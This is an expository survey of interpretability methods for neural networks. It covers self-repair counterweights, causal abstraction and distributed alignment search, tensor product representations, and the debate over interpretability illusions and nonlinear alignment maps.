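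Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair usually works this way. They call the later component a counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on when something breaks, because both could produce the same measurement. But if the researcher weakens the early signal gradually, a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, while a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold.

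To vary the signal, they put every replacement value v on one scale. For two prompts that differ in one fact, let m be the midpoint of a neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the present one. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 inserts the other prompt's value. For the neuron that is 5 on plural prompts and 3 on singular ones, the midpoint m is 4. Zeroing it is a dose of −4 on a plural prompt and +4 on a singular one. Zeroing therefore reverses the signal on plural prompts and exaggerates it on singular ones, instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but not for every pair of prompts.

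The experiments tested whether four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, could judge short factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two of the several hundred thousand MLP neurons had an outsized effect. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Giving them the values they took on the opposite statement removed between 52.7 and 56.6% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. This is about 0.26 to 0.28 on the patching scale used earlier, because a full switch of statements would reverse the margin, not just reduce it to zero.

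They then looked for later components that respond to the core. From the weights alone, they selected neurons and other directions whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true" and "false". For each, they measured how much of the margin disappeared when they swapped in its value from the opposite statement, and repeated this at several doses to the core. They fitted the line

contribution = own + γλ

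where "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A negative γ makes it a counterweight, and a positive γ makes it a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Of 81 components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was within 9% of a component's response range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In Gemma, one neuron reduced the margin by 2.1 in the ordinary run, but increased it by 3.9 once the core carried a strong enough opposite signal. A counterweight should behave this way, because pushing against the core favours the right answer when the core favours the wrong one.

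This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they studied, although another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line. They also tested an alternative explanation, that removing a large output shrinks the hidden vector and so makes the final normalisation scale up everything else. This effect accounted for at most 4.5% of the response.

The experiments do not establish that this single explanation covers self-repair in general. They covered one task, measured at one token, and the proportion of counterweights depends on how the components were selected. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the line may not apply to zero ablations, many of which fall outside the range covered by their tests. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis on the GPT-2 small task in which researchers had first reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads within reach fitted the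 line, and all seven were counterweights, but the other three remain unexplained. They did not test the Chinchilla model, where the attention block in layer 20 would be an obvious candidate.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence that later layers oppose earlier ones in undisturbed runs. They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream and compared the directions of these additions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For independent random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below the expected value of zero. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through. When Patrawala and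 colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

This supports the idea of a standing opposition, but it can't explain every case of self-repair. Researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2, which was one of the two model families without the pattern.

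## Interventions on distributed representations

Patching measures how much an activation affects the output, but not what the activation represents. Suppose that copying a vector from a run on "The parents" into a run on "The parent" makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. The vector may carry the subject's grammatical number, or it may carry the word "parents", from which later layers compute the number. To choose between these hypotheses, a researcher can write each one as a small program and check which program predicts how the swaps change the network's output.

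### Matching a network with a causal model

Geiger and colleagues used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. One program compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons came out the same. Another stores the first object and does all the comparing in its last step. Both programs always give the right answer, so a network's answers alone don't show which one it resembles.

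A program written as a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. A researcher can overwrite one variable with its value from another input, just as she can overwrite an activation. Here the base input is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F):

| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | Yes | False |
| Source | Yes | No | False |
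| Base, with "first pair equal?" from the source | Yes | Yes | True |
| Base, with the first object from the source | No | Yes | False |

She then makes the same swap in the network, at a part that might hold the answer to "first pair equal?". Without the swap, the network answers False to both inputs. If it now answers True, its output matches the first program's prediction.

This comparison, an interchange intervention, is the basis of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one. The pairing of variables with parts of the network is an alignment, and its score is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

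IIA = swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer / all swaps tested

When a task has two possible answers, a useless alignment can score 0.5 or more. For example, if the causal model predicts that 60% of swaps leave the answer unchanged, copying an activation that has no effect scores 0.6 in a network that makes no mistakes.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines what a perfect score would mean. A causal model is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the causal model's terms always gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. The causal model would then be right about how the network gets its answers as well as what they are. Each aligned part of the network would affect the answer exactly as its variable does in the causal model, for every combination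 of inputs.

This guarantee covers only activations that some input produces, because the researcher has no rule for translating any others into values of the variable, so it does not extend to zeroing or doubling the part. Other causal models may also be correct, including much less informative ones. For example, a model with no variables between input and answer scores perfectly on any network that makes no mistakes. Since experimenters test only a sample of swaps, a measured score of 100% is strong evidence of an exact abstraction but not a proof.

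### A swap that no choice of neurons can make

A low score may mean that the causal model is wrong, or that the researcher swapped the wrong part of the network. Suppose that two neurons store two variables, a and b, as

h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (a − b)/√2

In the base run, a = 1 and b = 0, while in the source run, a = 0 and b = 1. To change a to its source value and leave b alone, the researcher must set the activations to (0, 0).

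| Copied from the source | Resulting h₁, h₂ | Resulting a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| h₁ | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| h₂ | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 1 |

Copying h₁ changes nothing because h₁ has the same value in both runs. Copying h₂ changes both variables. The network produces the pattern (0, 0) whenever a and b are both 0, but copying neurons from this source cannot produce it, whichever ones are chosen.

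The swap becomes easy in the coordinates y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which equal a and b. The base is now (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (0, 0), which converts back to h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.

The linear two-unit network of Geiger and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is of this kind. To decide whether two inputs are both 1, it rotates them by 20 degrees, adds the two hidden values, and answers True if the sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Changing only the first input's variable from 0 to 1 should make the answer True. But copying the first hidden value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers False. The same swap in rotated coordinates gives 1.88, and the answer becomes True. A researcher who tried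 only single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't represent its two inputs separately, even though its hidden layer is just a rotation of them.

### Distributed alignment search

In these examples the right rotation is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from data. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number k of dimensions for the variable. For each base and source, DAS then computes a new hidden vector:

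h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R·h_base + P·R·h_source]

R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes the change. P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the opposite. So DAS applies R to both vectors, takes the k chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and applies Rᵀ to the combined vector. In the two-neuron example, the rows of R are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and P keeps the first coordinate.

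The network finishes its computation from h_new and produces a probability for each answer. The training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(causal model's answer | h_new)

summed over pairs of base and source. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the causal model gives after the same swap. The network's weights and the causal model are frozen. Gradient descent changes only R, using gradients that pass back through the frozen layers. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the effects of swaps, so a direction that has no influence on the output cannot lower its loss by itself.

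Rearranging the formula shows what DAS needs to learn:

h_new = h_base + RᵀPR(h_source − h_base)

When there is a single variable, only the k rows of R that P selects affect the intervention. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) therefore learns only k perpendicular directions, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns one. When there are several variables, each needs its own group of coordinates. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), which tests whether each position in a sequence has its own subspace, learns both the rotation and which coordinates to assign to each position.

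After training, the researcher freezes R and calculates IIA on pairs that she did not use to fit it. These held-out pairs matter in any comparison with neurons, because a search over all rotations should always do at least as well on the training pairs as a search over groups of k neurons. Swapping k neurons is the special case in which R only reorders the coordinates. A higher training score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a distributed code.

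The choice of swaps matters too. *The Geometry of Metaphor* patches between literal and metaphorical prompts and counts how often the model's judgment flips in the expected direction. Swapping the whole hidden vector might also score well, so the measure is informative only when k, the number of dimensions swapped, is small. A causal model with two variables gives a stricter test, because swapping one variable must leave the other unchanged. Even then, a high score on held-out data can have a misleading cause.

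### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to small ReLU networks that solved hierarchical equality perfectly, and then to a version of BERT they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. If someone is in a taxi, they are in a car, but "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so if someone is not in a car, they are not in a taxi. The proposed causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

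The table gives the highest IIA reached at any layer, measured on the training pairs. Guessing would score about 0.5. The neuron-aligned scores come from rounding the learned rotation to the nearest reordering of the original coordinates.

| Task | Variables in the causal model | Neuron-aligned | Learned subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | Whether each pair is equal | 0.73 | 1.00 |
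| Hierarchical equality | Whether the first pair is equal | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Hierarchical equality | Identity of the first object | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Sentence entailment | Word entailment and negation | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Sentence entailment | Word entailment | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Sentence entailment | Identity of one word | 0.50 | 0.96 |

On hierarchical equality, DAS fit some hypotheses much better than others. It found almost no support for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object, while the model with two equality variables scored 1.00 in the first layer of a 16-neuron network. That alignment used the whole layer, with eight dimensions per variable, but two per variable were enough to score 0.97. In the second layer, the best score fell to 0.57, presumably because the network had begun to combine the two comparisons into its answer.

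The evidence against neurons is weaker than it looks in the table. Geiger and colleagues also searched directly for groups of neurons, but they tried only neurons that were adjacent in the layer, although the order of neurons is arbitrary. The best such group scored 0.60 on the two-equality model, less than the 0.73 from rounding, so the search missed better groups. For a layer of 32 neurons, they tried 32 of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16. An exhaustive search was feasible in the smaller network, where there are 12,870 ways to divide 16 neurons into two groups of eight. At the reported speed of about one alignment per second, testing them all would take under four hours.

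The same search on BERT can't resolve the question. Its published scores are identical to those for hierarchical equality in all nine cells, which looks like a copying error. Even if the scores are correct, the "neurons" there are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues conclude that individual activations are insufficient units of analysis, because neurons have long been found to be polysemantic. But their theory does not depend on this conclusion. It allows alignments with neurons, directions or whole attention heads, and experiments must determine which work. They also worry that directions may be too restrictive, because some small recurrent networks store information in a nonlinear form that no rotation can separate.

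Another experiment in the DAS paper shows that a perfect score can leave open whether a subspace encodes a relation or only the things related. Geiger and colleagues froze the subspace they had found for a relation and searched inside it for a smaller subspace that encoded the identity of one of the things related. In the equality network, this search scored 0.51, which is about chance. The network had apparently kept whether the first pair was equal and discarded the identities of the objects. In BERT, the search inside the word-entailment subspace scored up to 0.98, so that subspace mostly stored the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the causal model's predictions were correct even though BERT may not yet have computed the relation at that layer.

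### Boundless DAS and the price range

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, and a vector with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 possible values of k to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS. It replaces the all-or-nothing projection P with a list M of numbers between 0 and 1:

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − M) ⊙ R·h_base + M ⊙ R·h_source]

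For a variable that occupies the first b rotated coordinates, the entry of M for coordinate j is approximately

Mⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^((j − b)/β))

Because b need not be a whole number, gradient descent can adjust it along with R. The temperature β starts high and falls during training. If b is 200 and β is 10, coordinate 190 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 210 takes 27%. When β reaches 1, the shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every entry of M to 0 or 1.

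Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. In the prompt, they gave Alpaca a price range and then an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly, and searched for the causal models' variables in seven of Alpaca's layers, at token positions from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt.

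| Causal model | Variable or variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range as a whole | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

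Suppose the base prompt gives a range of $1.30 to $8.55 and an amount of $3.50, and the amount in the source prompt is below that prompt's lower limit. Swapping the "above the lower limit" variable should change Alpaca's answer from yes to no. Such swaps had the predicted result up to 90% of the time. One of the two boundary models is a less detailed version of the other, so they do not compete. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca finishes the boundary checks around layer 10, just after reading the amount, and later copies the results to the last token.

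The low scores of the other two models are less conclusive. The range and its midpoint depend only on the first part of the prompt, which comes before the amount. Alpaca could store them at those earlier tokens, which the search did not cover, and use attention to retrieve them when needed.

Wu and colleagues ran several tests to check whether the boundary result was a product of the search. They trained a left-boundary alignment on prompts with a range of $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it without further training on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. The alignment for both boundaries reached 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt, and again when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These transfers are the best evidence in the study, because a rotation that only pushed the model towards the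 word "Yes" would have failed when the answer words changed.

An untrained copy of the model shows why such tests are needed. It could not do the task at all, yet Boundless DAS found subspaces in its first layer with an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Wu and colleagues even found a subspace that made the untrained model favour "dog" and "give", but that subspace's IIA fell to 0% on all the transfer tests. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in small random networks, where DAS could raise IIA only if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. For almost any behaviour, a large enough random network apparently contains a direction that produces it on the training pairs.

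In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the hidden vector, or about 200 to 400 dimensions. A single direction could in principle store the answer to a yes-or-no question, so Alpaca may store the variables redundantly, or the training used to find the subspace may have stopped before reaching the smallest one that works.

### Searches that find nothing

Boundless DAS can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in addition, in two checkpoints from a study of post-training. The learned subspaces took up about half of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the exact answer that the causal model predicted in 1.6% of cases (one pair) for one checkpoint and 12.5% (eight pairs) for the other. Guessing would do even worse, because the answer is a whole number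 rather than a yes or no.

The models may still have a variable for the carry. The search used 1,024 training pairs to fit a rotation matrix with nearly 17 million entries, so it may have missed a good subspace. Wu and colleagues add that the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, or may solve the task in a way the researcher hasn't thought of. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reduces the risk of overlooking the network's method by taking its candidate variables from a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the language model. The paper then uses DAS to test whether those variables affect the language model's output.

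### Editing sentences inside a vector

The causal models so far have one or two variables with a few possible values. A sentence has many words, any of which can appear in many positions. If a hidden vector were just the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test an older proposal by Smolensky, the tensor product representation. It combines each word, called a filler, with a vector for its position, called a role, and adds up the combinations:

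h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. W and b convert the result into a vector of the right length.

In a small version, each word is a single number, with cats = 2 and dogs = 5, and the roles are subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2(1, 1) + 5(1, −1) = (7, −3), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (7, 3). Apart from a factor of √2, this is the two-neuron code from before, with the subject as a and the object as b. To change the subject of "cats chase dogs" to wolves = 3, we subtract 2(1, 1) and add 3(1, 1). This gives (8, −2), which changes both numbers but leaves the object as dogs.

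McCoy and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They chose the fillers and roles for each task, then fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the formula match the model's hidden vectors as closely as possible. Unlike DAS, this training doesn't use the results of interventions, so it can't produce a formula that is good only at steering the output.

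They first replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input, at every layer, with vectors from the formula. With the best set of roles, average accuracy on each task was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own. They then edited the model's own vectors instead, subtracting the formula's vector for one combination of word and role and adding its vector for another.

| Edit | Share of edits with the predicted result |
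|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a Python program | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

For example, after the edit that changed 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −34 instead of −14. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 0.903. Some of the failures may be the model's ordinary mistakes, since it solved only 76% of the logic problems without edits. It solved at least 94% of the problems in every other task.

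These edits change the vectors at many tokens and layers at once. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the word being replaced or moved, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. So information about how the words fit together is spread over several tokens as well as many coordinates.

In another test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without showing it certain words in certain roles, then measured how well it approximated the vectors for inputs containing those combinations. If GPT-OSS stored an unrelated vector for each combination, as in a lookup table, the formula would have no basis for predicting the unseen ones. It did clearly better than that on every task except arithmetic, so GPT-OSS seems to combine words with roles systematically. They also edited the vectors at full stops in seven language models, with high accuracy.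 However, a separately trained decoder read out the results, so those experiments are evidence of what the vectors contain, not of what the models use.

McCoy and colleagues warn that studying single neurons will not help if a network stores information in subspaces that don't line up with individual neurons. Their edits are good evidence of such storage in GPT-OSS's hidden vectors, but they did not compare these edits with interventions on MLP neurons. A neuron that takes its input from a distributed code can still have a single meaning. In the tiny code, a neuron with input weights of 0.5 and 0.5 receives (7 − 3)/2 = 2, the number for cats, from "cats chase dogs". It would receive 2 whenever cats are the subject, whatever they chase.

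## When a successful intervention supports the wrong explanation

An intervention can change a model's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts even though the hypothesis is wrong about how the model works. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and some of them affect learned subspaces much more than neurons.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the network's output is y. The x coordinate is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, while y is 0 on every input. The output is therefore always 0, and the network does not use grammatical number.

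A researcher takes a singular base, (−1, 0), and a plural source, (1, 0), and patches different parts of the vector.

| Patched from the source | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

To patch along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, she measures how far each vector extends along d, which is −0.71 for the base and 0.71 for the source. She then adds the difference, 1.41d = (1, 1), to the base. The result is (0, 1), a vector the network never produces by itself.

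This direction combines a coordinate x, which tracks number but has no effect on the output, with a coordinate y, which affects the output but never tracks number. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant. A researcher who tried only this direction would wrongly conclude that the network uses it to represent number. If the direction makes an angle α with the x axis, the patch changes the output by 2 sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect, as DAS does, will therefore tend to find an equal mixture of x and y.

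MLP blocks have many directions that could form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the block's output. Activity in those dimensions can still track a feature present in the block's input. Activity in the remaining dimensions can push the residual stream in any direction, even if that activity never varies with the feature. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the illusion in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream, including blocks that play no part in the task.

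### Name order in GPT-2 small

They tested this with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 made no significant contribution.

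Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction in that block's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. They mainly measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A reduction of 100% makes the two logits equal, and a larger reduction gives the wrong name the higher logit.

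| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Model answers with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that three name-moving heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
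| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-coordinate example. Patching one direction had a substantial effect, but patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

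Held-out data did not expose the problem, even though the test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues exposed it by fitting a direction in the activations of a copy of the block with random weights. When they added the resulting change to the real block's output, the logit difference fell even further. The success of the original direction is therefore no evidence that the block had learned anything about name order. The illusion was slightly stronger with 100 dimensions than with one.

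The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact in a layer where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction in the neuron activations, and the interventions closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. After they removed the part of each direction that the down-projection ignores, every intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can apparently create a new pathway through a layer whether or not the layer stores the fact.

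### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the label "illusion" and to some of the evidence. But the two groups agree about where GPT-2 small represents name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the best direction after layer 8 had an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations.

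They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 small gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also warn that the reduction in logit difference can be misleading, since a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. The criticism is fair, but the two names' probabilities in GPT-2 small are typically much further apart. The right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction in logit difference would lower this to about 6 times. That is a large effect for one direction in one block, because the signal normally comes from four heads together.

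Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction look illusory. They use a tiny network from the original paper, in which an input x produces the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Both groups regard h₃ as carrying the signal. Copying h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the h₃ direction that has no effect on the output and patched with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose to just 1.8.

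The 1.8 depends on the length of that vector, which is 0.45, but the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say it would strengthen their case. The hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction in this network also passes the rescaled test, because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. The example therefore can't establish whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones in a real model, where the down-projection reads 768 dimensions. Their more general point still holds that a direction the model uses may lie partly in dimensions that later weights ignore, so a loss of effect is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

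Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for facts, but they fitted each direction to a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer for that pair, and many directions may do that.

The groups still disagree about whether the MLP block plays no part in the task or has two directions that both carry name order and cancel each other out. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1, patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1, and patching both changes nothing. Both descriptions imply the same result for every swap, so more swaps can't decide between them. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover.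 Makelov and colleagues doubt that strong signals would cancel almost perfectly in one MLP block after another, and point out that similar directions exist even when the weights are random.

Their view is more convincing if the aim is to explain ordinary runs, in which the supposed signals have no net effect. It matters less to someone who only wants to steer the model. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

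### Maps that do the network's work

DAS can only rotate or reflect the hidden vector, so it can't isolate a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. A more flexible map could, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that solves it.

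The proof assumes that different inputs produce different hidden vectors, that every possible answer results from some hidden vector at each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can. Roughly, if a hidden vector identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return a hidden vector that makes the network give that answer. The map would then be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

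To test whether training would find such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations matched the two equality variables much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the original DAS results. With the nonlinear map, scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the researcher could no longer tell where the network stored the variables. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map still had an IIA of over 80%.

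Another experiment used the task of choosing between two names, on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the first or the second name was repeated. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect in randomly initialised models of every size, before any training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

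This is a good reason to restrict maps to rotations. A rotation can only select which combinations of coordinates to swap. It can't compare two names, so the rest of the network has to do that. Later blocks also start by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by matrices, so they can easily use information stored along directions.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the same conclusion but admit they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. Rotations also miss nonlinear variables, but without the restriction to rotations, there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Researchers had the same difficulty with flexible probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one of several proposed answers.

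New kinds of test data can help reveal a wrong explanation. The nonlinear map did well on held-out sentences with familiar names, but its IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so it had apparently learned how to handle particular names. A held-out test is therefore useful only if its data differ from the training data in a way that makes the learned shortcut fail. Testing with unfamiliar names did not reveal the problem with the illusory direction in GPT-2 small.

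### Activations that no input produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patched vector (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigated how often interventions produce such vectors. They proved that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce one unless the vectors from ordinary runs fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if those vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

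Three common methods all moved hidden vectors measurably away from their natural distribution: shifting a vector by the average difference between two groups, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a subspace with Boundless DAS. Other interventions may move them much further, since some researchers multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Leaving the natural range does no harm if the rest of the network ignores the change. If the next step multiplies the hidden vector h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

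W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A patch that changes a value from 2 to 5 is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether the value is positive. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. A change with no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer.

An unnatural vector can support the wrong explanation when it activates something that is normally inactive. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Inside the circle, h₁ + h₂ is never more than 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0. For the patched vector (1, 1), it outputs 0.5. If this pushes the model's output in the direction the hypothesis predicts, the researcher will count the result as a success, even though the model never gets its answers this way. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious.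 They also describe patches that change the network's behaviour only in untested contexts, so a swap may appear to change only one variable when it has changed others too.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training, called the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps the patched vectors closer to natural ones. In the Boundless DAS experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the patched vectors more natural without making the interventions less accurate. A second version penalises deviations only along the directions that carry the causal model's variables. In small artificial tasks, it improved results on inputs unlike those used for training.

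Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step. The original penalty also discourages harmless deviations, and a small deviation can still do harm if it crosses a threshold. But the penalty would apply to the patch in the two-coordinate example, because (0, 1) is far from every natural vector.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even if a swap produces only natural vectors, several explanations may fit its success. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

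The first search looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. When the neurons' activations were interpreted as the outputs of logic gates, 25 different explanations fitted exactly. A second search worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched their variables.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
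|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
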